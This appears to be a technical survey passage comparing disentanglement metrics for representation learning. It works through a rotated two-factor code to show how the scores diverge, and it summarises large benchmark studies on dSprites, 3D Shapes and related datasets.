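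Both metrics remain in use. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) applies the FactorVAE metric to a newer family of generative models, which gradually transform noise into data. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses both and describes the β-VAE metric as more sensitive to how much information the code preserves overall. That is plausible because the metric's classifier receives every unit as input, but the model without rotation shows that the metric can still miss the loss of a whole factor.

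### The Interventional Robustness Score

The FactorVAE metric depends on a unit's variance, which is an average. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, consider the worst case instead. Their example is a robot that relies on units for shape and position to grasp objects. The robot may fail if an unusual colour suddenly changes one of those units, even if this rarely happens.

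The Interventional Robustness Score, or IRS, asks how far changes in the other factors can move a unit while its own factor stays fixed. For unit z and factor i, one calculates it in five steps:

1. Set factor i to a value a, let the other factors vary, and compute the mean of z.
2. Keep factor i at a, set the other factors to particular values b, and measure how far z moves from that mean. Call the distance d(a, b).
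3. Find the largest distance over all possible b.
4. Average this largest distance over the values of a.
5. Divide by the largest distance of z from its overall mean when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols,

IRS = 1 − E_a[ max_b d(a, b) ] / D

where D is the distance in step 5. A score of 1 means that the other factors never affect the unit. The score for the unit is its highest IRS over all the factors, and the factor that gives this maximum counts as the one the unit represents. To score a whole model, Suter and colleagues average over the units and give more weight to those with a larger D.

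The worst case can strongly affect the IRS, even when it is rare. Suppose size is uniform between −1 and 1, and a unit equals the size except at one of the 40 rotations, where it is 1 too high. Rotation accounts for only about 7% of the unit's variance. But for a given size, the unit's mean is 0.025 too high, and its largest deviation from that mean is 0.975. With no factor fixed, the largest deviation from the mean is 1.975, so the IRS is 1 − 0.975/1.975 ≈ 0.51.

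Suter and colleagues found a unit of this general kind in a DIP-VAE trained on dSprites. Its average value changed almost linearly with size. Among the 50 units of the five models they tested, it ranked in the top 18% on a score based on Eastwood and Williams's work and in the top 33% on one based on mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the horizontal position, vertical position or rotation could change its value considerably. The other two scores compare the unit with one factor at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of several.

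Suter and colleagues also allow for factors that are correlated because they share a cause. For example, if a 3D printer makes certain shapes mostly in certain colours, a unit that records only the shape of its products will seem to respond to their colour. To avoid this, the score measures how the unit responds when someone sets the colour independently of the shape. Researchers can estimate this response from an ordinary labelled data set by reweighting the images, provided that the factors do not cause one another and the data contain the necessary combinations. dSprites needs no reweighting because every combination occurs once.

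A representation can have a high IRS and still be incomplete. In the earlier code whose ten units all copy the horizontal position, each unit scores 1. This is a reason to report the IRS alongside a measure of how much information the code keeps. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models on four scores, including the IRS and a measure of informativeness.

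### Consistency and restrictiveness

The skewed code at the start of this section has one unit that looks pure to the encoder and another that looks pure to the decoder. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, explain such cases by dividing disentanglement into two properties. Take a unit that is supposed to control size:

- The unit is consistent with size if the size of the object never changes while the unit stays fixed, whatever the other units do.
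- The unit is restricted to size if changing the unit alone never changes anything except size.

A unit disentangles size if it is both consistent with size and restricted to it. In the skewed code, z₁ = x is consistent with position, because fixing it fixes the position, but it is not restricted to position, because raising it while z₂ stays fixed also shrinks the shape. The unit z₂ = x + s is restricted to size but not consistent with it, since the same value of z₂ gives a large shape on the left and a small one on the right.

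A group of units is consistent with its factors exactly when the remaining units are restricted to the remaining factors. So if every unit is consistent with its own factor, or every unit is restricted to its own factor, both properties hold for every unit and the code is fully disentangled.

Shu and colleagues found both kinds of partial success among the models that Locatello and colleagues had released. In one model of 3D Shapes, one unit always determined the object's colour, but changing that unit could also change the type of object. In another, changing one unit altered only the colour, but the colour produced by a given value of that unit depended on the other units.

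A single row of a traversal, made by varying one unit from one starting image, can show whether the unit changes anything besides its factor. This tests restrictiveness, which is only half of the definition. Testing the other half, consistency, requires comparing images in the same column, where the chosen unit has the same value but the other units differ.

For the encoder, Shu and colleagues turn consistency into a score between 0 and 1. With two factors x and s, the score of unit z₁ for x is

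c = 1 − E[ (z₁(x, s) − z₁(x, s′))² ] / E[ (z₁(x, s) − z₁(x′, s′))² ]

The numerator uses pairs of images that share x, and the denominator uses random pairs. If the unit depends on x alone, the numerator is zero and the score is 1. If sharing x makes no difference, the score is 0. The test for restrictiveness changes x while holding the other factors fixed, and measures how much the other units change.

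Computing these scores requires pairs known to share certain factors, but it doesn't require knowing the values of those factors. This can be useful when values are hard to assign. For instance, it is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define a scale for styles of glasses. The scores also allow for dependent factors, because the varying factors are sampled from their distribution given the fixed one.

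Although neither property implies the other, Shu and colleagues found a strong correlation between them in 864 models trained on 3D Shapes, which they could not explain. They suspect that this correlation has misled other researchers, who trained models with labels for one factor and assumed that this would disentangle the factor. In theory, such labels guarantee only consistency.

### How the rotated code scores

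One can calculate the scores of the code rotated by 30 degrees from its equations, without training any model. If two images share their position x and their sizes differ by Δs, their codes differ by

|Δz₁| = |Δs| sin 30° and |Δz₂| = |Δs| cos 30°

so the ratio of the first difference to the second is tan 30° ≈ 0.58 for every pair. If the images share their size instead, the ratio is 1/tan 30° ≈ 1.73. Averaging over pairs does not change either ratio. A linear classifier can therefore answer "position" whenever the first entry is smaller and "size" whenever the second is smaller, and it will never be wrong. The β-VAE metric gives the rotated code 100%.

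The FactorVAE metric gives the same result. Both units already have variance 1 over the whole data set. When position is fixed, the variance is about 0.25 in z₁ and 0.75 in z₂, and when size is fixed, these values swap. In a batch of 100 images, the variances will differ slightly from these figures, but their ratio will stay the same because both units vary only with the one remaining factor. All the votes for position therefore go to z₁ and all those for size to z₂, so the score is 100%.

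The same argument holds for any angle below 45 degrees. At 44 degrees, the units are almost equal mixtures of the two factors, but one of them still moves slightly less when position is fixed, so both metrics still give 100%. At exactly 45 degrees, the units move equally and both scores fall to chance, which is 50% for two factors. For the β-VAE metric, this assumes that the factors have the same distribution; otherwise, the classifier could use the overall size of the differences. Beyond 45 degrees, the units exchange roles and the scores return to 100%. In a trained model, noise and irregular responses would probably lower the scores somewhat before the angle reached 45 degrees.

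The other two scores measure how strongly the wrong factor affects a unit, so they fall gradually. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the consistency score is

1 − sin² θ = cos² θ

which is 0.75 at 30 degrees, and restrictiveness has the same value. The IRS needs factors with a limited range, because a normal variable has no largest value. If position and size are both uniform between −1 and 1, the largest effect of size on z₁ is sin θ, and the largest deviation of z₁ from its mean is cos θ + sin θ. The score is therefore

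IRS = 1 − sin θ / (cos θ + sin θ) = 1 / (1 + tan θ)

The table compares the four scores for these uniform factors.

| Rotation | β-VAE metric | FactorVAE metric | Consistency | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 100% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 30° | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 44° | 100% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics do not detect the rotation because they depend only on whether there is a reliable difference between the units, not on its size. A code can get a perfect score on either metric even if almost half of each unit's variance comes from the wrong factor.

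## Tests by statistics: how strongly each unit is related to each factor

An observational metric needs only a sample of images with known factor values, whereas the interventional metrics need images chosen to hold one factor fixed or to change it. The tester encodes the images and builds a table with a row for each latent unit and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how strongly that unit is related to that factor, and a formula reduces the table to a single number.

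Each row of the table holds one unit's relations with all the factors. A formula that compares the entries in a row tests modularity, since a modular unit has one large entry and zeros elsewhere. A formula that compares the entries in a column tests compactness, since a column holds all the units' relations with one factor. Testing explicitness requires a predictor that receives all the units at once.

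The code rotated by 30 degrees is a convenient example, because one can work out its scores by hand. Position x and size s are again independent standard normal variables. The correlations are:

| | Position x | Size s |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| z₂ | −0.50 | 0.87 |

The squares of these correlations, 0.75 and 0.25, are shares of variance. Every score below is computed from the same four correlations, but the scores for how well the code separates the factors range from about 0.05 to 0.96.

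### The Mutual Information Gap

Chen and colleagues fill the table with mutual information. Their score, the Mutual Information Gap or MIG, compares the two most informative units for each factor:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

Here K is the number of factors, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the units that carry the most and the second most information about factor vₖ. The formula subtracts the second unit's information from the first's because several units can be informative about the same factor. If ten units all copied the horizontal position, a score based only on the best unit would be perfect, but the gap would be 0. Dividing by the entropy H(vₖ) puts factors with 3 values and factors with 40 on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

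Chen and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the encoder's full distribution q(z | x), including its noise, in one pass through the data set. Other researchers estimate it by sorting each unit's values into bins and counting. Galperin and Köthe, for example, use 20,000 images and 20 bins with an equal number of images in each.

For two jointly normal variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − r²). In the rotated code, each unit therefore carries −½ log 0.25 = 0.693 nats about its main factor and −½ log 0.75 = 0.144 nats about the other. The gap is 0.55 nats for both factors.

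This figure can't be normalised as it stands, because the formula uses the entropy of a discrete variable. Dividing each factor into 32 equally likely levels gives it an entropy of 3.47 nats and makes the MIG about 0.16. With finer levels, the entropy keeps growing while the information in the rotated units hardly changes, so the MIG approaches 0. A perfect code would score 1 at any resolution. The normalised MIG thus depends on how finely the factors are labelled as well as on the angle of rotation.

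MIG compares units for one factor at a time, so it tests compactness. The code that packs two factors into one unit, z₁ = 32 × column + row, scores a perfect 1 if no other unit carries information about either position, even though the code is not modular.

### Separated Attribute Predictability

The SAP score has the same structure but a different table. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts each factor from each unit alone, and enter its R², the share of the factor's variance that the line explains. For a discrete factor, they fit thresholds on the unit and enter the classification accuracy. Units that barely vary get 0. The score is then the difference between the two best units, averaged over the factors:

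SAP = (1/K) Σₖ ( S₍₁₎ₖ − S₍₂₎ₖ )

The rotated code has R² values of 0.75 and 0.25 for each factor, so its SAP is 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues introduced SAP because they found that the β-VAE metric often did not match latent traversals. On dSprites, their DIP-VAE-I scored 98.7 on that metric and a β-VAE with β = 60 scored 95.7, but the β-VAE separated the factors better in the traversals. The SAP scores matched the traversals, with 0.55 for the β-VAE and 0.19 for DIP-VAE-I. The β-VAE's images were much blurrier, with about six times the reconstruction error, which SAP does not measure.

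Kumar and colleagues note that SAP can be high even when one unit captures two factors, and low even when disentanglement is good, since two units may follow the same factor and nothing else. In that case, they suggest grouping correlated units and computing the score for groups. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) accordingly classes both SAP and MIG as tests of completeness, Eastwood and Williams's word for compactness.

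### The Modularity score

In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) read the table along its rows. Let mᵢₖ be the mutual information between unit i and factor k, and let θᵢ be the largest entry in the row. An ideal row would keep θᵢ and have zeros everywhere else. The deviation from this template is

δᵢ = Σ mᵢₖ² / ( θᵢ² (K − 1) )

where the sum runs over all factors except the one with the largest entry. The Modularity score is the average of 1 − δᵢ over the units. It is 1 if every unit is informative about one factor only, and 0 if every unit is equally informative about all of them.

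For the rotated code, δ = 0.144² / 0.693² ≈ 0.04, so its Modularity is 0.96. Because the entries are squared, small amounts of information about other factors barely lower the score. Even an unwanted entry half as large as the main one lowers a unit's score by only 0.25 with two factors and 0.06 with five.

A code can have high Modularity without covering every factor. The ten copies of the horizontal position, for example, would score 1. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore pair Modularity with an explicitness score. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on the whole code to pick out the images with that value, and measure how reliably the regression ranks those images above the others. When they trained β-VAEs on pictures of video game characters, a higher β improved modularity but worsened explicitness, which a single score would have hidden. This is what one would expect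 if a high β makes the model drop information.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) derive the table from trained predictors. Their framework, known as DCI after the three scores it reports, uses a separate predictor for each factor, trained to recover the factor's value from all L units. The entry Rᵢₖ is the relative importance of unit i in predicting factor k, scaled so that each column adds up to 1.

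Eastwood and Williams used two kinds of predictor. One was Lasso, a linear regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. Each unit's importance is the absolute value of its weight. The other was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and has its own measure of how much each input contributes.

Disentanglement, D, tests modularity. Divide row i by its total to get shares Pᵢₖ that add up to 1, and compute one minus their entropy:

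Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ

The logarithm has base K, so a unit that matters equally for all K factors scores 0, and a unit that matters for only one scores 1. D is the average of these scores weighted by each unit's total importance, so unused units don't affect it.

Completeness, C, applies the same formula to the columns:

Cₖ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢₖ log_L Rᵢₖ

Informativeness, I, is the prediction error, or in later work one minus the error, so that 1 is best.

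The best linear predictor of position in the rotated code is x = 0.87z₁ − 0.50z₂. The absolute weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.63 and 0.37, and the predictor of size has the same weights in the opposite order. The entropy of a 63–37 split is 0.95 bits out of a possible 1, so D and C are both about 0.05. Informativeness is perfect, because the predictions have no error.

Completeness and informativeness can change separately in trained models too. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) increased the number of components in its model from 10 to 30. On 3D Shapes, informativeness stayed at 0.999, but completeness fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as the information about each factor spread over more components.

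The predictors in DCI take all the units as input together, whereas MIG, SAP and Modularity relate one unit to one factor at a time. This difference matters for codes like the modular one from dSprites, z₁ = (column + row) mod 32 and z₂ = (column + 2 × row) mod 32. On its own, z₁ carries no information about the column or the row, and z₂ shows only whether the column is odd or even. A table of mutual information would therefore be almost all zeros, but the two units together determine both positions, so a sufficiently powerful predictor could recover them.

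### What DCI-ES adds

A predictor's success depends on how powerful it is. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, illustrate this with three representations: the true factor values with some noise, the raw pixels, and a linear mixture of the factors. A linear predictor does well on the noisy factors but cannot remove the noise. It does badly on the pixels, though a powerful enough predictor does better on them than on the noisy factors. A linear predictor recovers the factors perfectly from the linear mixture, even though an even mixture has the worst possible disentanglement, D = 0.

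They therefore add a score for explicitness, E, which measures how much power a predictor needs. One trains a series of predictors of increasing capacity, for instance deeper and deeper trees, and plots the test error against the capacity. Then

E = 1 − A / [ ½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*) ]

where A is the area between this curve and the lowest error that the representation allows, κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error of a guess that ignores the representation, and ℓ* is the best possible error. If the simplest predictor already does as well as any other, A is 0 and E is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows, E is 0.

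They also report the size S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of units, because larger representations tend to be easier to use. On MPI3D-Real, a set of about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors, autoencoders with 5 units had an explicitness of 0.74, and those with 500 units had 0.93.

Eastwood and colleagues also connect the scores to identifiability. If there are as many units as factors and D, C and I all equal 1, the code meets the strict form of the definition, provided that the predictor ignores every unit with an importance of zero. If only I and E equal 1, and the simplest predictor is linear, the code contains the factors up to an invertible linear transformation. The rotated code is an example, with I = E = 1 and D = C ≈ 0.05.

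The choice of predictor can change the results considerably. For raw pixels from MPI3D-Real, D was 0.22 with a neural network and 0.84 with a random forest. The β-VAE, which had been trained to disentangle, scored 0.46 and 0.39 respectively. So D scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same type of predictor.

Across 30 representations, E had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on 14 simple tasks, while D and C had much weaker correlations. E's advantage is partly due to the choice of tasks. The predictors had to compute weighted sums of the factors or decide whether a factor was above its median, which a linear predictor can do from any code that contains the factors in linear form, rotated or not.

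### What InfoMEC adds

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, go back to mutual information and build a separate score for each of the three properties. They divide each entry by the entropy of the factor, which gives the normalised mutual information NMI, and remove units that hardly vary. Their modularity score, InfoM, starts from the share of the largest entry in each unit's total:

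InfoM = [ average over units of (largest NMI / sum of NMI) − 1/K ] / (1 − 1/K)

Subtracting 1/K and rescaling makes the score run from 0 to 1. InfoC, which measures compactness, does the same for each factor, using the number of units in place of K.

Hsu and colleagues prefer to measure the largest entry's share of the unit's total rather than the gap between the two largest entries, because the gap doesn't depend on the smaller entries. Suppose one unit has entries of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0 for four factors, and another has 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The gap is 0.3 for both. The largest entry makes up 67% of the first unit's total but only 40% of the second's, so the units score 0.56 and 0.20.

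InfoE, for explicitness, is the relative reduction in prediction error when a linear model can use all the units. For a continuous factor, this is R². The rotated code scores 1 on InfoE and 0.66 on both InfoM and InfoC, where 0.66 is the ratio 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.144) = 0.83 after rescaling.

Hsu and colleagues also estimate mutual information differently from earlier scores. They found that binning results depended heavily on the choice of bins, so for continuous units they use an estimator based on distances between neighbouring points. They also avoid the random forests of DCI, whose scores depend on settings such as tree depth.

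They compared both sets of scores on four image data sets, and the table gives the averages. QLAE is their own model, an autoencoder that rounds each unit to one of ten learned values.

| Model | InfoM | D | InfoE | I | InfoC | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
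| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The two systems rank the models similarly for modularity and explicitness, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.77, but less so for compactness, at 0.59. InfoC ranks β-TCVAE first, while C ranks QLAE first. Hsu and colleagues think InfoC is right because β-VAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which they say amounts to optimising for compactness. That argument seems hasty, because the rotated code has a total correlation of 0 but is not compact.

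All of Hsu and colleagues' models had twice as many units as factors. If all the units are in use and each follows only one factor, some factors must have more than one unit, so a perfectly modular model cannot also be perfectly compact. Hsu and colleagues give modularity priority and treat compactness as the least important of the three properties. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, make the same choice and report both InfoMEC and DCI.

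### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers who prove identifiability theorems mostly use another score, the mean correlation coefficient or MCC. It pairs each factor with a different unit, choosing the pairs so that the correlations are as strong as possible, and averages their absolute values:

MCC = max over π of (1/K) Σₖ | corr(vₖ, z_π(k)) |

The matching step is necessary because the order of the units is arbitrary. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) gives the example of a model that recovers two independent factors perfectly but in reverse order. Without matching, the average correlation is 0. *ICE-BeeM* also uses MCC to compare training runs. A high value means that the random starting point has little influence on the code.

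The usual correlation falls below 1 if a unit is a curved function of its factor. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) therefore uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 for any function that always rises or always falls.

In the rotated code, each factor has a correlation of 0.87 with its matched unit, so the MCC is 0.87. MCC has a high minimum when there are few factors. A 45-degree rotation mixes two factors evenly but still gives an MCC of 0.71. Four factors can mix so evenly that every correlation, and therefore the MCC, is 0.5.

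MCC requires a one-to-one match, whereas a linear regression from all the units to each factor tests only whether the code is right up to a linear transformation. The rotated code gets an R² of 1. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), which applies MCC to the internal activations of language models, calls MCC the more conservative measure on the grounds that MCC ≤ R ≤ R². But R² cannot be greater than R when R lies between 0 and 1. If a single unit has a correlation of 0.8 with a single factor, the MCC is 0.8 and R² is 0.64, so MCC can be higher or lower than R².

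### What recent papers report

The preference for MCC is specific to research on causal representation learning and non-linear ICA. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, searched for papers in this field from 2020 to 2025. Of the 62 they found, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI, and none used MIG. More recently, *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports MCC for all its data together and for each domain separately. It also reports the Amari distance, an older measure of how far an estimated unmixing matrix is from the true one, ignoring order and scale.

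Papers that train models to disentangle images tend to report DCI, usually alongside other scores. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) reports it with MIG. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports D, MIG and the FactorVAE metric, and *Decafs* (2026) reports the same three scores and SAP.

A score's name does not always show what it measures, so a reader has to check the formula to know whether it tests modularity or compactness. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025), a paper on tabular data, reports MIG, DCI, SAP and a matched correlation much like MCC. It describes disentanglement as how concentrated each factor is in one unit, and completeness as how specific each unit is to one factor, which is the reverse of Eastwood and Williams's usage. Its SAP compares the best single unit with a predictor that uses all the units, instead of with the second-best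 unit.

### Why the rotated code gets such different marks

The table shows how the scores change with the angle of rotation. MIG is unnormalised and given in nats. It has no upper limit here because an exact copy of a continuous factor carries infinite information about it. D is calculated from the absolute values of the linear weights.

| Rotation | Modularity | MCC | InfoM | MIG (nats) | SAP | D |
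|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 44° | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 45° | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every score falls as the angle grows, so they would all rank these codes the same way. They also detect the rotation long before 45 degrees, unlike the β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics, which still give 100% at 44 degrees. But the scores differ widely in how much they penalize a given rotation.

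Part of the disagreement comes from the entries in the table. At 30 degrees, the weaker relation is 58% as strong as the main one when measured by correlation or linear weights, 33% by variance and 21% by mutual information. The rest comes from the formulas applied to those entries. Modularity squares the 21%, which reduces it to 4%. Entropy has the opposite effect because it is nearly flat around an even split, so D is almost the same for a 63–37 split as for a 50–50 one.

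Applying D's entropy formula to other entries separates these two effects. It gives 0.05 for the absolute weights, 0.19 for their squares and 0.34 for the mutual information. The 0.34 comes from the same table that Modularity uses, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.96 is due to the formula alone.

"Relatively invariant" has no fixed limit, so each metric uses its own, and none of these scores is the correct one. At 15 degrees, size accounts for 7% of the variance of z₁. Modularity is still nearly perfect at that point, but D has already fallen by three quarters. A score of 0.5 therefore means little without the name of the metric, and even then it is mainly useful for comparing codes under identical conditions.

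### Splitting a factor between two units

The cosine-and-sine code is modular but not compact, so it can show which of the two properties a metric tests, unlike the rotated code, which has neither. Suppose a code for dSprites stores rotation in two units, cos θ and sin θ, and has one perfect unit for each of the other factors. The table gives the scores that the two units, or the rotation factor, would receive.

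| Score | Mark | Does the split lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, InfoM, D | 1 | No |
| MIG | 0 | Yes, as far as possible |
| InfoC, C | Between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| MCC | Between 0.55 and 0.78 | Yes, by an amount that depends on where the angle starts |
| SAP | Between 0 and 0.61 | Yes, by an amount that depends on where the angle starts |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness | 1 | No |

MIG is 0 for this factor because the cosine and the sine carry equal amounts of information about it. Completeness (C) is less severe when the code has more units. If two units out of ten share a factor equally, C is 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70 for that factor, but it is 0 if the code has only those two units.

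If the angle θ is treated as a continuous number, SAP depends on where its range starts. When θ runs from 0° to 360°, a linear fit on the sine unit explains 61% of the variance in θ and a fit on the cosine unit explains none, so the SAP is 0.61. When θ runs from 45° to 405°, which describes the same rotations, each unit explains 30% and the SAP is 0. MCC also depends on the starting angle, because it scores this factor by the correlation with the matched unit, which falls from 0.78 to 0.55.

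The explicitness score is 1 because the angles lie on a circle, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A linear model still cannot output the angle in degrees, so InfoE would be only 0.61 if one treated rotation as continuous.

Joshi and colleagues tested codes of this kind on artificial data. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although each factor was still fully recoverable from its own units. D stayed close to 1 throughout.

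The same thing happens in trained models. On 3D Shapes, the entropy-ordered flows of Galperin and Köthe spread each hue evenly over a pair of units, which is a natural way to store a position on a colour circle. Three VAEs had a higher MIG than any of the flows. Yet the flow with λ = 1 had the highest D of all the models, and it scored 0.80 on the FactorVAE metric, close to the best VAE's 0.83. Whether the flow or the VAEs disentangle better depends on whether one thinks a single unit should hold a hue.

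A tester can also score groups of units instead of single units, as Kumar and colleagues suggested. The cosine and sine of an angle can then count as one compact part of the code. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video, divides the units into one group per factor and computes DCI from predictors that each receive a whole group. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) uses models that store each factor as a vector and applies PCA to these vectors before computing DCI and the FactorVAE metric. The result of scoring groups depends on how the tester forms them, because putting position and size in the same group would hide any mixing between them.

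## Large training experiments on benchmark datasets

Most disentanglement scores require images with known factors, so researchers compare training methods on a few datasets with complete labels. Higgins and colleagues trained only ten copies of each model. From 2019 on, other teams trained thousands of models on several datasets, enough to distinguish a method's effect from chance.

### The datasets

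Where dSprites has only flat white shapes, the other standard datasets add colour, depth, lighting or real cameras. (3D Shapes also goes by the name Shapes3D.)

| Dataset | Images | Factors, with number of values | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Renderings of cars | Car model (183), direction of view (24), height of view (4) | A factor with many values and no natural order |
| SmallNORB | Grey photographs of toys | Category (5), direction of view (18), height of view (9), lighting (6) | Real objects and changing light |
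| 3D Shapes | Rendered rooms with one object | Colours of floor, wall and object (10 each), size (8), shape (4), direction of view (15) | Colour and perspective |
| MPI3D | Photographs of a robot arm holding an object | Object's colour (6), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two joints of the arm (40 each) | A real robot and camera, with a small object |

Locatello and colleagues also made three variants of dSprites in which the factors no longer determine every pixel. Color-dSprites gives the shape a random colour, and Noisy-dSprites fills the background with random noise. In Scream-dSprites, the background is a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* in a random shade, and the shape appears as an area of inverted colours. A model has to use capacity to encode these backgrounds or ignore them. In sample reconstructions, the models left out the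 noise in Noisy-dSprites, but on Scream-dSprites they failed to reproduce the shape.

Nearly all these datasets have a few known factors with discrete values, which vary independently and occur in every combination. This suits methods that push latent units towards independence, so failure on such data is strong evidence against a method. Success is much weaker evidence that the method would work on ordinary photographs, where factors are often correlated.

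### Fourteen thousand models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, the two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, their name for Burgess and colleagues' method of gradually adding capacity. They tested each method at six regularisation strengths, such as β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 for β-VAE. For each combination, they trained models on eight datasets with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the other random choices in training. This gave 6 × 6 × 50 × 8 = 14,400 models. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, ten latent units and 300,000 training steps, so on any one dataset only the method, the strength and the seed could cause differences in the scores.

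The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. A run with a lucky seed and a poor regularization strength often scored higher than a run with an unlucky seed and a good strength. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

Both averages appear to date from the study's first version, which covered seven datasets and six scores. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) summarises that version and gives the same 37%. The later version adds the MPI3D dataset and the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS). On average across its full table of results, method alone explains 43%, and method and strength together explain 64%. The increase is mainly due to the IRS,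 which depends much less on the seed than the other scores do.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For the Mutual Information Gap (MIG), the variance divides as follows:

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 72% | 89% | 11% |
| dSprites | 27% | 71% | 29% |
| 3D Shapes | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 10% | 29% | 71% |

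When results vary this much, comparing one training run per method, or the best of several, gives little information about which method is better.

### Choosing a model without labels

If the seed matters this much, users need a way to recognise a good run, but they can't compute the disentanglement scores without factor labels. Locatello and colleagues examined four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the sampled codes. None was consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

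They also tested whether good settings carry over from one case to another. They picked a seed, a score and a dataset, and found the method and strength with the highest score. Then, using a different seed, they compared this setting with a randomly chosen one. The table shows how often the selected setting did at least as well over 10,000 trials.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
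| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Because ties count as successes and there are 36 settings, a random choice would succeed about 51% of the time. Selection therefore helps a good deal when one already has labels for the dataset, but hardly at all when both the dataset and the score change. Good strengths transferred reliably only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which are almost the same dataset. Even with the right setting, the 50 runs vary greatly in quality.

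Sunny Duan and colleagues proposed another approach in 2019. They expected disentangled models trained with different seeds to resemble one another more than entangled models do, so they favored models that resembled the others. Locatello and colleagues mentioned this method as a possible solution but did not test it.

### Means and samples

The methods mostly achieved their objectives. As the regularisation of β-VAE and β-TCVAE became stronger, the total correlation of the sampled codes fell, but that of the means rose substantially. FactorVAE showed the same effect more weakly. In DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlated means directly, the total correlation of the means stayed low.

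For example, suppose the means of two units each have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder's noise adds 0.5 to each variance. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.4. For normal variables, the total correlation is 0.51 nats for the means and 0.09 for the samples. A penalty on the samples is therefore small even though the means are strongly related, and the model can reduce it further by adding noise.

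### Usefulness for later tasks

Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentanglement helps a later learner by training classifiers to predict the factor values from each representation. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training examples. Most disentanglement scores were correlated with accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but the correlation was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. It is also unclear whether separating the factors caused the higher accuracy, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information the code contains, which helps any classifier.

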